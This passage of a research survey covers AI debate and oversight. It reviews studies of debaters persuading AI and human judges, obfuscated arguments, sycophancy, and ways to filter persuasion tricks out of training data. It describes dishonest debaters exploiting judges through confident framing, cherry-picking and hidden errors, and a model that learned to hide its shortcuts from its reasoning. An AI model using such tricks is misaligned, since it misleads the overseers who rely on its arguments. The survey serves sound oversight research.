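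Even if a trick helps both debaters equally on average, it can still lower accuracy. It may work very well in some speeches and badly in others, which makes the comparison noisier. If this doubles the variance, so that $\sigma = 1.41$, accuracy drops to 76%. If the trick instead adds no noise but is worth 0.5 more to the wrong side, accuracy drops to 69%.

An opponent can do more than offset cherry-picking, because each side has a reason to present what the other leaves out. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, provided the decision-maker can verify what they present. A sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker may not need the competition, since they can assume that whatever a party withholds would hurt its case. For a less sophisticated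 decision-maker, competition isn't generally enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are strongly opposed. Two debaters with opposite answers meet the key condition, which the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise as requiring that at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it is.

Debaters also need room to present the evidence. In the earlier ten-item example, a judge who saw three favourable items from one advocate was right 58% of the time. If an opponent may also show three items, both sides can fill their quota in 82% of cases, leaving the judge with a tie, and overall accuracy is still 58%. If the judge sees all ten items, accuracy rises to 73%. Real evidence varies in strength, so debaters with little space could still help by choosing their strongest items. But the word limits that restrain long-winded critics can also prevent an opponent from correcting a selective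 account.

### More persuasive advisers, with and without an opponent

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested how judge accuracy changes as advisers become more persuasive. They used hidden science fiction stories and verified quotations, as in the human debates at New York University. To make the advisers more persuasive, they drafted up to 32 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model without access to the story rated most convincing, regardless of which answer was correct.

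| Help available to the judge | AI judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

The table shows results with highly persuasive advisers. As debaters became more persuasive, the AI judge's accuracy rose, because they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. As consultants became more persuasive, accuracy fell, because they improved more at defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary assistants start out bad at defending false claims, so selecting for persuasiveness can improve that skill more. Facing an opponent apparently made much of that improvement ineffective.

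When human judges still chose wrongly after a debate, the most common reason was that the honest side had made a weak case, usually by picking poor quotations. The human debates had the same problem. An opponent can supply missing evidence only if it notices which evidence matters.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, checked whether these results held across nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the adviser. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. When the advisers had an article that the judge couldn't see, all but the weakest judge were also more accurate with debate than when answering alone.

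On text questions where the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, the benefit of debate mostly disappeared. Compared with answering alone, judging a debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and hurt both the weakest judge and the judge that was the same model as the debaters. More persuasive debaters improved accuracy only modestly, and mainly on tasks where the judge couldn't see the article. Much of the advantage that Khan and colleagues found may therefore have come from debaters retrieving evidence for the judge rather than exposing bad arguments.

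Kenton's 2024 team also studied cases where the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to ordinary use. Without an opponent, the adviser was about as convincing when its choice was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. This didn't always raise overall accuracy, because the model chose correctly 84% of the time on text questions without a hidden article. A judge who approved every answer to those questions would be right 84% of the time, but its verdicts couldn't be used to train the model to choose better.

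### Tricks that suit one side better

Khan and colleagues came close to testing cancellation directly. They compared debates in which the debaters could only quote the story, could only argue in their own words, or could do both, as in the usual version. The AI judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with argument alone. Adding free argument to the quotations made the judge less accurate, even though the same model argued both sides. On balance, the debaters' own words helped the wrong side more, and the opponent didn't cancel the difference. The researchers kept the free argument because it is more natural for human readers.

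Their debaters also tended to concede when assigned a wrong answer, so the researchers adjusted the prompts and questions to reduce this. Some of the honest side's advantage may therefore come from the other side's tendency to concede. Training a model to win could remove that tendency, although judge accuracy rose slightly when Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters to win.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) gives further evidence that arguments for the two sides differ. Four models gave their opinions on 145 moral dilemmas and other disputed questions, each repeated and reworded to find out which opinions were stable. The models then debated with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. They won more often when they defended their own opinion, which fits the hope that sincere argument has an advantage.

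When GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own opinion as clearer, more relevant and containing more evidence. The researchers point to studies in which people put more effort into lies and tell longer stories, but say it is unclear whether this applies to AI. If it does, a judge who rewards polish could favour the dishonest debater.

The experiment can't settle this, because the questions had no correct answers. The judge also chose the same position in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, no matter which models argued it. A model that shared the judge's opinion would therefore have won often without arguing any better.

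Speaking order can also give one side an advantage. When debaters took turns, the second speaker won far more often than chance in five of the six pairings that Carro and colleagues tested in 2025. The first speaker can't answer the second speaker's final point. But Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that judges were no less accurate when debaters took turns than when they wrote simultaneously. The last word may matter less on factual questions. The second speaker's advantage can also partly average out if the honest debater speaks second half the time, but not if a critic always speaks last.

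### Errors that are hard to find

An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the mistake is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports tests with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and had no solution at the time.

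Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one of them is false. The judge has time to examine only one step, which the honest debater chooses. If every step looks equally plausible to the debater, the chance of choosing the false one is 1%. The debater can object that a chain of 100 uncertain steps is unreliable, but the same objection applies to many good arguments. So the judge can't tell whether an argument is sound by how hard it is to refute.

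Confident framing and obfuscation therefore need different defences. A debater can answer "this is explicitly stated" by asking for the quotation, but no single question exposes an error hidden in a long derivation. People came up with obfuscated arguments, so transcripts of human debates could teach a model the technique. A model might also produce such an argument by accident when it defends a wrong answer with a long calculation.

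Theorists have since designed debates that limit the problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that it arises because a computation that an AI system can check quickly may be far too long for a person to check, so the debaters have to split it into smaller questions and follow only a few. In one proposed design, prover-estimator debate, honesty is the best strategy on all but a small fraction of questions. However, the debater who challenges a false claim may need a complicated strategy that depends on what the dishonest debater is doing.

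*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a newer design with a stronger guarantee. If the original claim is right, one debater can always win by breaking it down honestly. If the claim is wrong, the opponent can win with overwhelming probability by following a prescribed procedure, whatever the dishonest debater does. Like the earlier theoretical results, this guarantee doesn't show that a human judge will ignore a confident tone.

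### Human judges who start with an opinion

People have no strong views about a hidden story, but supervisors often have opinions that a debater can exploit. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies.

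Even without an opposing debater, consultants were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. Those arguing for the right answer persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, while those arguing for the wrong answer persuaded 51% of the judges who had started out right. Still, it is a serious failure when a single misleading adviser overturns half of the correct judgments.

Debate mainly protected people with mainstream views. Among those who began with the right answer, about 13% switched to the wrong one after a debate, compared with 36% after a consultancy. Sceptical participants ended up 4.7 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, a difference that chance could explain.

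Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger, more recent experiment on less familiar subjects, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. It used 507 human participants and 10 scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended opposite statements in three turns each, of at most 100 words. Neither copy had a hidden text to quote from.

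Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a consultant. The gain with debate is unlikely to be due to chance. The final level is less convincing, because 53 of 92 people answered correctly, and coin tossing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. People in the debate condition also started out less accurate, so they had more errors to correct. Debate seems to have removed a false belief more reliably than it produced a correct one.

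Confidence gave some indication of which verdicts to trust. Among people who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it with others, 61% were right. Of those who were at least 85% confident, 75% were right, but they made up only about a quarter of the group. A supervisor could use the confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking.

### AI judges often trust the critic

AI judges benefited less consistently in the same 2026 experiment. These are the results for judges that hadn't received an artificial belief:

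| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and the small Gemma model were clearly larger than chance would explain. Most of these judges could already answer many of the questions correctly, so a debate could add little and could still mislead them. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell with consultancy, from 84% to 77%, so having an opponent didn't clearly help that judge.

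The researchers also instructed some judges to begin with a true or false belief about the topic. Among these judges, debate improved the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but pushed Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further towards the belief it was given. Claude's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false. Claude may have favoured arguments that supported its belief, or it may just have been following its instructions.

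*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a more specific account of when an AI judge benefits from debate. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic could either agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged the solution. The judge's score gave equal weight to how well it identified right solutions and how well it identified wrong ones. Adding a critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, compared with having the solver defend its solution alone, and had no clear effect in the other two. With a simpler prompt, one of those gains fell by half, to about 7 points.

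Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked less when they had a critic. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and otherwise tended to summarise what it had read. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but before relying on a critic, a developer can measure whether it is better than the judge and whether the judge checks its claims.

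A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), added mathematics problems and found a benefit in five of eight pairings. In one of the new results, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only a solution, 0.682 when the solver also argued for it, and 0.746 when a critic took part as well. The critic apparently cancelled the harm from one-sided argument but did not make the judge better than it was with the solution alone.

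In the update, Elasky and colleagues are also more pessimistic about how judges use critics. In the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it correctly identified) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Critics make more mistakes on hard problems, which judges also find hard, so this gap doesn't prove that the judge was following the critic. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit came from judges accepting the critic's answers unchecked when the critic was the better classifier. If so, a critic that had learned to bluff from human reviews could lead the judge to repeat its errors.

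A commenter on the update objected that this wasn't really adversarial debate, since the critic could agree with the solver. A critic with no reason to win has less use for tricks. The lack of competition may also explain why replies between the solver and critic didn't improve accuracy in these experiments. When Kenton and colleagues trained critics to win in 2026, letting the solver reply made solutions produced with a weakened judge nearly as accurate as those produced with a stronger judge and no replies. Replies may be worth adding mainly when there are bluffs to expose.

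Whether training judges on human debates helps depends on what they learn to imitate. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 569 examples from the New York University debates. Its accuracy improved when it learned to give only the correct answer, but got worse when it also learned to reproduce the human judges' reasoning. The researchers think that deliberation is difficult for models and that copying human reasoning kept the judge from learning it efficiently. This is a rare case in which imitating human text about arguments measurably harmed an oversight model, although it doesn't show that the judge learned to fall for any particular trick.

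### What a jury can fix

Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes, but it makes the verdict less accurate if a trick leaves each judge more likely to be wrong than right. If each of seven independent judges has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 71% of the time, but this falls to 29% if a trick reduces each judge's chance to 40%.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes a similar distinction between random errors, which can be reduced by asking enough people, and systematic errors, which remain however many people are asked. In a 2026 theoretical paper, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues applied this distinction to debate. According to Carro and colleagues, that paper argues that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries might reduce the risk if their members are diverse enough not to share the same errors.

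In an older experiment, Khan and colleagues asked the same AI judge for several verdicts and took the majority. This raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points in debates but lowered it slightly in consultancies. One interpretation is that the judge's errors were partly random when there was an opponent, so voting could reduce them, while a lone consultant pushed every verdict in the same direction.

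In a 2026 experiment, Carro's team combined the individual verdicts of human judges, giving more weight to confident judges. Group accuracy measured this way rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the verdicts did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. It therefore seems better for developers who use human judges to collect verdicts separately than to have the judges discuss them.

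Discussion could do harm when the judges were copies of one model. The researchers gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true belief and others a false one, then let them discuss a debate. In panels of three, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a lone judge with the wrong answer. The gap is suggestive but could be due to chance. Requiring the panel to agree was more clearly harmful, lowering accuracy from 49% to 44%.

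Panels of seven drawn from different models improved from 58% to 64% during discussion. Their members also had different personas, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas. The debaters' positions and arguments were fixed in advance, and nobody trained the debaters against the panel. A debater rewarded for persuading a panel would have a reason to look for mistakes that all its members share.

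## Can argument data be filtered or reweighted to remove the tricks?

Developers can make a known trick rarer by filtering or reweighting argument data if a person or program can recognise the trick in the text. This works fairly well for insults and some fallacies, may work for confident framing, and works badly for cherry-picking. Most of the evidence concerns other habits, such as flattery or writing in capitals. Researchers have tried a few of these methods on arguments, but none measured whether judges became more accurate.

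### Giving each speech a weight

Ordinary imitation counts every example equally. A developer can instead multiply the loss on each example $i$ by a weight $w_i$:

$$L_w(\theta) = -\sum_i w_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Filtering is reweighting with every weight set to 0 or 1. Giving a speech a weight of 2 has the same effect as including it twice. A model that imitates perfectly will use a habit as often as it occurs in the weighted data, so a developer can predict a filter's effect by adding up the weights.

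Imagine 1,000 debate speeches, half of them for the right answer. Confident framing appears in 40% of the speeches for right answers and 60% of those for wrong ones, or 50% overall. Speeches for right answers win 90% of the time with the framing and 75% without it. For wrong answers, the figures are 25% and 10%. The framing adds 15 points on either side, so it is a persuasion trick. Here is what a model would learn from different selections:

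| Training data | Speeches | Confident framing overall | Confident framing for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 50% | 60% |
| Winners only | 500 | 51% | 79% |
| Right answers only | 500 | 40% | – |
| Winners for right answers only | 405 | 44% | – |
| All speeches, reweighted | 1,000 | 40% | 40% |

Keeping only the winning speeches leaves the framing about as common as before, although 81% of the winners argue for the right answer. The filter removes mostly speeches for wrong answers, which use the framing more often, but this is cancelled out because, among speeches for right and wrong answers alike, the filter favours those that use the framing. Of the 95 speeches that won with a wrong answer, 75 use it. A debater trained on the winners that could tell when its answer was wrong would learn to overstate its case in those debates more often than the original speakers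 did.

Keeping only speeches that argue for right answers works better, but it leaves no examples of defending a wrong answer. That may suit a critic, but not a debater that must argue for whichever answer it is assigned.

The last row keeps every speech but reweights those for wrong answers. Confident ones get a weight of 2/3, so 300 count as 200, and plain ones get a weight of 3/2, so 200 count as 300. Confident framing is then equally common in speeches for right and wrong answers. The uneven weights slightly reduce the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, to about 920 equally weighted speeches.

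Balancing the sides mainly helps when the data trains a judge. A judge trained on the original speeches to predict the right answers would learn that confident speeches are wrong 60% of the time, and a dishonest debater could exploit that rule by writing plainly. After balancing, confident framing doesn't predict the answer, so training doesn't reward the judge for using it. A debater trained on the balanced data would still use the framing 40% of the time. To make it rarer, the developer has to reduce the weight of confident speeches on both sides. Giving all 500 of them a weight of 1/4 would cut the rate to 20%, but would lose most of what those speeches could teach about evidence.

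### Training models to avoid fallacies

The most direct attempt to remove bad arguments from a model's writing comes from Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*. They call their method fallacy-informed preference optimisation, and it has four steps:

1. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, on 1,968 short human arguments, each for or against a given claim.
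2. For each argument, ChatGPT wrote four fallacious ones on the same topic and side. The types of fallacy followed the mixture in the collection that Zhijing Jin and colleagues had built.
3. The models learned to give the original argument a higher probability than its fallacious counterparts.
4. At the same time, the models learned to name the type of fallacy in each argument, with larger penalties for mistakes on common types.

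If $y^+$ is an original argument and $y^-$ a fallacious one of type $k$, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} - \lambda\left[f_0 \log P(\text{sound} \mid y^+) + f_k \log P(k \mid y^-)\right]$$

Here $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the loss from the third step, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the fourth step, $f_k$ is the share of fallacies of type $k$, and $f_0$ is the smallest such share. GPT-4 then checked the models' arguments for fallacies.

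| Share of arguments with a fallacy | Llama-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Before imitation | 55% | 38% |
| Before imitation, with fallacies explained in the prompt | 21% | 18% |
| After imitation | 34.5% | 32.5% |
| After the best of four standard preference methods | 26% | 27.75% |
| After the full method | 17% | 19.5% |

The first two rows come from 100 topics and the others from 400 test items, so only large differences between the two groups are informative. The drop for Llama-2 after imitation suggests that copying human arguments helped. Part of the drop may be due to length, since the human arguments had only 5 to 20 words, which left little room for mistakes. Explaining fallacies in the prompt did about as well as the full training method, so a developer could try that first, although every prompt would then have to include the explanation.

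Nearly all of the improvement came from one fallacy, faulty generalisation, which fell from 27.5% to 7% of Llama-2's arguments. The other types together rose from 7% to 10%. Appeals to emotion rose from 4 to 10 out of 400 arguments, which could be chance. On 100 topics from another source, Debatepedia, the share of Llama-2's arguments with a fallacy fell only from 58% to 45%. Faulty generalisation didn't fall on those topics, and appeals to emotion rose from 7% to 12%. The model seems to have learned to avoid faulty generalisation only on topics like those it trained on.

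The labels are probably good enough for comparisons like these. A majority of human annotators agreed with GPT-4's label in 95.5% of the cases they checked, though they saw the label before answering, which makes agreement more likely. Annotators also preferred the full method's arguments to the imitation model's, by 46% to 23%. But Mouchel and colleagues didn't test whether the arguments led anyone to accept fewer false claims, and fallacy labels largely miss confident framing and cherry-picking.

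The arguments in each pair also differ in source, with the preferred one always from the human collection and the rejected one always from ChatGPT. A model could therefore reduce its loss partly by writing less like ChatGPT, whether or not it learned anything about fallacies.

### Finding the examples that teach a habit

Removing a habit from a large data set requires some way to find the examples that teach it. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed one in 2025, using what they call persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction $v$ in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery. To score a training example, the developer compares the activations $a$ for the example's reply $y$ with those for the reply $y'$ that the model would have written anyway:

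$$\text{score} = v \cdot \left[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\right]$$

A high score suggests that training on the example may push the model towards the trait. The subtraction matters because a model learns little from a reply it would already have given.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested this score and several alternatives by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining. When half the data was harmful, this usually reduced the harmful trait a great deal. They also trained a model on a collection of real conversations written by people. Using the whole collection raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its score for "evil" replies from 0.5 to 2.3 on a 100-point scale. Using only the safest 5% of the conversations, as picked by a simpler filter that left out $y'$, gave the same score of 67 for following instructions and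 an evil score of only 0.8.

The quick filters did worse when the harmful examples didn't resemble the trait. The simplest filter sometimes failed completely when the harmful data consisted of mistakes in school mathematics. Methods that estimate each example's effect on the model's weights were more reliable, but Kowal and colleagues needed about 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples that way, compared with 57 seconds for the simplest filter.

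No known study has used persona vectors to clean debate speeches. Chang and colleagues came closest, but the persuasion vector they used for steering had little effect. A vector for overconfidence looks more promising. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) planted overconfidence and four other habits in 5% of an assistant's training examples, then tried to keep the model from learning them. Steering the model with such a vector during training substantially reduced the habits, as did subtracting a detector's score from the reward.

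Deleting individual tokens was less reliable. It worked better on a habit that depends on particular words, in this case mentioning goblins, than on a diffuse one like overconfidence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that deleting tokens did less unintended damage than deleting whole documents when they removed medical knowledge from pretraining data. But medical text is full of recognisable terms. Deleting tokens can't fix an argument that sounds certain just because the debater left out "perhaps".

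#### When no example looks bad

A model can learn a habit from a data set in which no single example seems to show it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo 3 7B, a model with published training data, gave up a correct answer after the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% when the model trained on about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, although the researchers found no pair that showed this behaviour.

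The cause seems to have been which model wrote each answer. In about half the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a very small one wrote the rejected answer. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and training on them with the labels swapped produced 0.6%. Removing the 60,000 pairs that looked most responsible for the behaviour made no difference, and Blank and colleagues estimate that a developer could delete over 70% of the data without reducing it. Training a model simply to imitate the preferred answers passed on less than half as much of the behaviour.

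Researchers who use argument data should watch for differences between the writers as well as between the texts. If a strong model writes all the preferred speeches and a weak one writes all the rejected ones, a debater may learn any difference between the two models, including how they persuade. The argument pairs that Mouchel and colleagues used have this problem, but those that Arnesen and colleagues used avoid it because one model wrote both speeches.

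Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, reduced the same kind of sycophancy without changing the data. They added a penalty to the ordinary training loss $R$:

$$L(\theta) = R(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\nu(z,v)^2\right]$$

The term $\nu(z,v)$ measures how much the model's preference for one answer over another depends on the sycophancy direction $v$ in its activations $z$. The model may still represent that an answer flatters the user, but it loses reward if it prefers the answer for that reason. This penalty worked on models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, where the tested methods that changed only the data or the loss had failed.

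A judge needs much the same ability. It can detect that a debater sounds confident, as long as this doesn't affect the verdict. That seems a better goal than making the judge unable to detect tone, though no known experiment has tested the method on judges of arguments.

### Labelling the trick instead of deleting it

Conditional training keeps all the data and puts a label before each example. The model learns to predict the text given the label, and the developer later asks for the label they want. With a label $c$, the loss on an example becomes

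$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid c, x)$$

In the invented debate data, a developer could label 500 speeches "confident" and 500 "plain", train on all of them, and then ask the model for plain speeches. If the labeller mislabelled 10% of each kind, confident framing would appear in 10% of the speeches the model wrote under the "plain" label. A filter that used the same labeller to remove confident speeches would leave confident framing in 10% of the remaining data, and it would also throw away half the speeches, along with whatever they show about finding evidence.

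In 2023 Tomasz Korbak and colleagues used this approach during pretraining for purposes such as making text less toxic. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, used it on a much larger scale to improve general ability. A model graded documents, and the researchers put either a label from "low" to "high" or a short written critique before each one. For a model of 7.5 billion parameters trained from the start with labels on its mathematics and code, the average test score rose from 43.1 to 48.7. Critiques worked somewhat better than labels.

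The grading criteria Cui and colleagues used show how the method could go wrong on debates, which they didn't train on. Their grader rewarded expertise and a high density of accurate facts. Information density also best predicted how persuasive chatbots were in political conversations, where many of the extra claims were false. If the grader can't check the facts, a speech crammed with dubious claims may get a "high" label, and a developer who then asks for high quality will get more speeches like it.

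### Asking for the trick during training

Inoculation prompting also keeps the bad examples, but adds an instruction to produce the bad behaviour. The developer removes this instruction after training. Two teams published the method under the same name in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction after training, the model replied in English but still often used capitals. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish words less surprising, so training does less to change the model's general habits. The same should apply to overstatement. If the instruction "overstate your evidence" raises the probability of "clearly" from 0.1 to 0.6, the loss on that word falls from 2.3 to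 0.5 before any training.

The other team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, offer a rough formula for the result:

$$\text{change in ordinary use} = k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

$T^*$ is how strongly the training examples show the trait, $T_s$ is how strongly the untrained model shows it when given the instruction, and $k$ is how much of the change from training remains when the instruction is removed. In a small test, $k$ was close to 1. Suppose $k$ is exactly 1, and confident framing appears in 50% of the speeches and 10% of what the untrained model writes without the instruction. Ordinary imitation would add 40 points to the model's rate. If the instruction raises the untrained model's rate to 45%, training adds only 5 points, and the final rate without the instruction is 15%. If a weaker instruction raises it only to 20%, training adds 30 points, and the final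 rate is 40%.

Developers can therefore compare instructions before training by checking which one brings out the trait most strongly. This may fail if the model refuses to misbehave. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), instructions to give harmful advice often had little effect on models before fine-tuning, possibly because the models refused. Models should be less likely to refuse a request to sound more certain.

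#### A test on ChangeMyView

Wichers and colleagues tried the method on human arguments. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on about 24,000 posts and replies from ChangeMyView, chosen because the replies were both persuasive and abusive. During training, each prompt included an instruction such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post". Four of the five instructions led to less harassment than training normally and asking for polite replies afterwards. A Claude model also rated the replies as slightly more persuasive, perhaps because it rates abusive replies lower.

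This shows that a model can imitate human arguments without copying one of their bad habits, abuse. But abuse is easy to name and measure, and it isn't among the tricks most likely to mislead a judge. The test also used a model to rate persuasiveness and didn't record whether the arguments were true.

The method can be sensitive to wording. In an experiment on flattery, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was right worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was. Preliminary tests on the Reddit data suggested that the method also becomes less effective with longer training. It can also block a good trait that tends to accompany the unwanted one. Inoculating a model against playfulness stopped it from learning empathy, and a debater inoculated against sounding certain might also stop stating well-supported claims firmly.

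#### When the habit comes back

The trained model may still show the unwanted behaviour when a prompt resembles the inoculation instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied bad behaviour to an invented "quarantine" token, but prompts that only mentioned a sandbox or a simulation could also trigger it. Even a negated version of the instruction often did. This could be a serious problem for debaters, whose ordinary prompt tells them to argue for one side. That is close to an instruction to argue one-sidedly, so the trick might return in actual debates.

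Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, found a partial remedy. They assumed that most examples mix good and bad behaviour and that only 5% are clean. They repeated the clean examples until these made up a quarter of the training data, and paired them with varied ordinary prompts. The other examples kept the inoculation instruction. In all six tests, models trained this way showed the unwanted trait less often under ordinary prompts than models trained with standard inoculation, and on average they kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples also helped when they were only 1% of the original data.

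In Dymkiewicz and colleagues' tests, treating a mixed example as clean made the unwanted trait much more common, while treating a clean one as mixed did little harm. So a developer with debate data should put a speech in the clean set only after someone has checked it against the story. Five per cent of the 564 human speeches that Arnesen and colleagues used would be about 28, few enough for one person to check. Dymkiewicz and colleagues didn't use argument data, though the trait to keep in one of their tests was confident language.

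### Rewriting the speeches

A developer can also edit the arguments, for example by creating counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a speech with the same evidence but different styles. One version might say that a passage "suggests" a motive and the other that the motive "is explicitly stated". To teach a judge model to ignore the difference, the developer can add a penalty of $(s_1 - s_2)^2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are its scores for the two versions. A debater should instead learn from whichever version fits the evidence.

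Changing the training data has modestly helped reward models, which tend to overvalue features such as jargon and length. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on pairs made by rewriting ordinary assistant answers, the share of cases in which the models disagreed with people fell from about 39% to 33%. No known study has repeated this with debate speeches.

The other way is to rewrite every argument in neutral language. The model that rewrote peer reviews for Ma and colleagues had the authors' replies to work from. A rewriter needs information like this to match its wording to the strength of the evidence. Replacing every "clearly" with "possibly" would also mislead, by making well-supported claims sound weaker than they are.

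Rewriting can add habits as well as remove them. For example, models add adjectives to human drafts even when asked for minimal edits. If people wrote all the originals and a model wrote all the neutral versions, a student model could also learn the difference between human and model writing, as OLMo apparently did. Using the same model to write both versions would reduce that risk. No known experiment has trained debaters on neutral rewrites of human speeches and measured the effect on judges.

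### What cleaned data can't fix

Cherry-picking is the hardest trick to filter out, because a filter that receives only the speech can't detect what the speaker left out. For the New York University debates, a developer can give the filter the full text of the story being debated, but nobody may have a full list of the evidence for a claim about an entire scientific field. Removing false statements doesn't solve this either. In their experiment, Chang and colleagues removed the deceptive arguments, but attempts to persuade still spread to new topics.

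Some of the methods also require someone to know which answer is right. The weights of 2/3 and 3/2 work only if the developer can tell which speeches defend wrong answers, and supervisors most need help on questions where they can't tell. Using the judges' verdicts as a substitute would hide the problem. In the invented data, speeches for wrong answers use confident framing 1.5 times as often as speeches for right answers, but the framing appears in 51% of winning speeches and 49% of losing ones. A developer who took the winners to be right would conclude that the two sides use it about equally and wouldn't reweight the speeches. Collecting more verdicts of the same kind won't help, because the framing itself causes some of the wrong verdicts.

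A critic also has to recognise a trick to expose it. If a developer deletes every example of selective quotation, the critic may no longer notice when a debater does it. This favours methods that keep the examples and label them. Training a model to name fallacies while it learns to avoid them is a reasonable compromise, although Mouchel and colleagues don't report whether their models became better at spotting fallacies in other people's arguments. There is some reassurance about deletion from Rathi and Radford, who removed medical text from pretraining and could still train their models to handle medical requests appropriately, though a medical question is easier to recognise than a misleading quotation.

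#### Hiding the trick instead of removing it

A trick may also survive in a form the developer's test misses. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A debater penalised for the word "clearly" could similarly learn to sound certain in other ways.

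Fel and colleagues found that after a model was trained against a detector, the information the detector had picked up could move to a different direction in the activations, or remain in a pattern that no simple detector of that kind could find. In most of their experiments, a newly fitted detector could find it again. Developers should therefore test a cleaned model with a detector that was not used in the cleaning. For an oversight model, they should also check how often judges accept its false claims, because that rate can stay high after the familiar signs of a trick have disappeared.

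#### Reward training after cleaning

Editing a few thousand debate speeches can make a model show a trait from pretraining less often, but probably won't remove the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for several traits form early in pretraining and still affect the model's behaviour after all later training.

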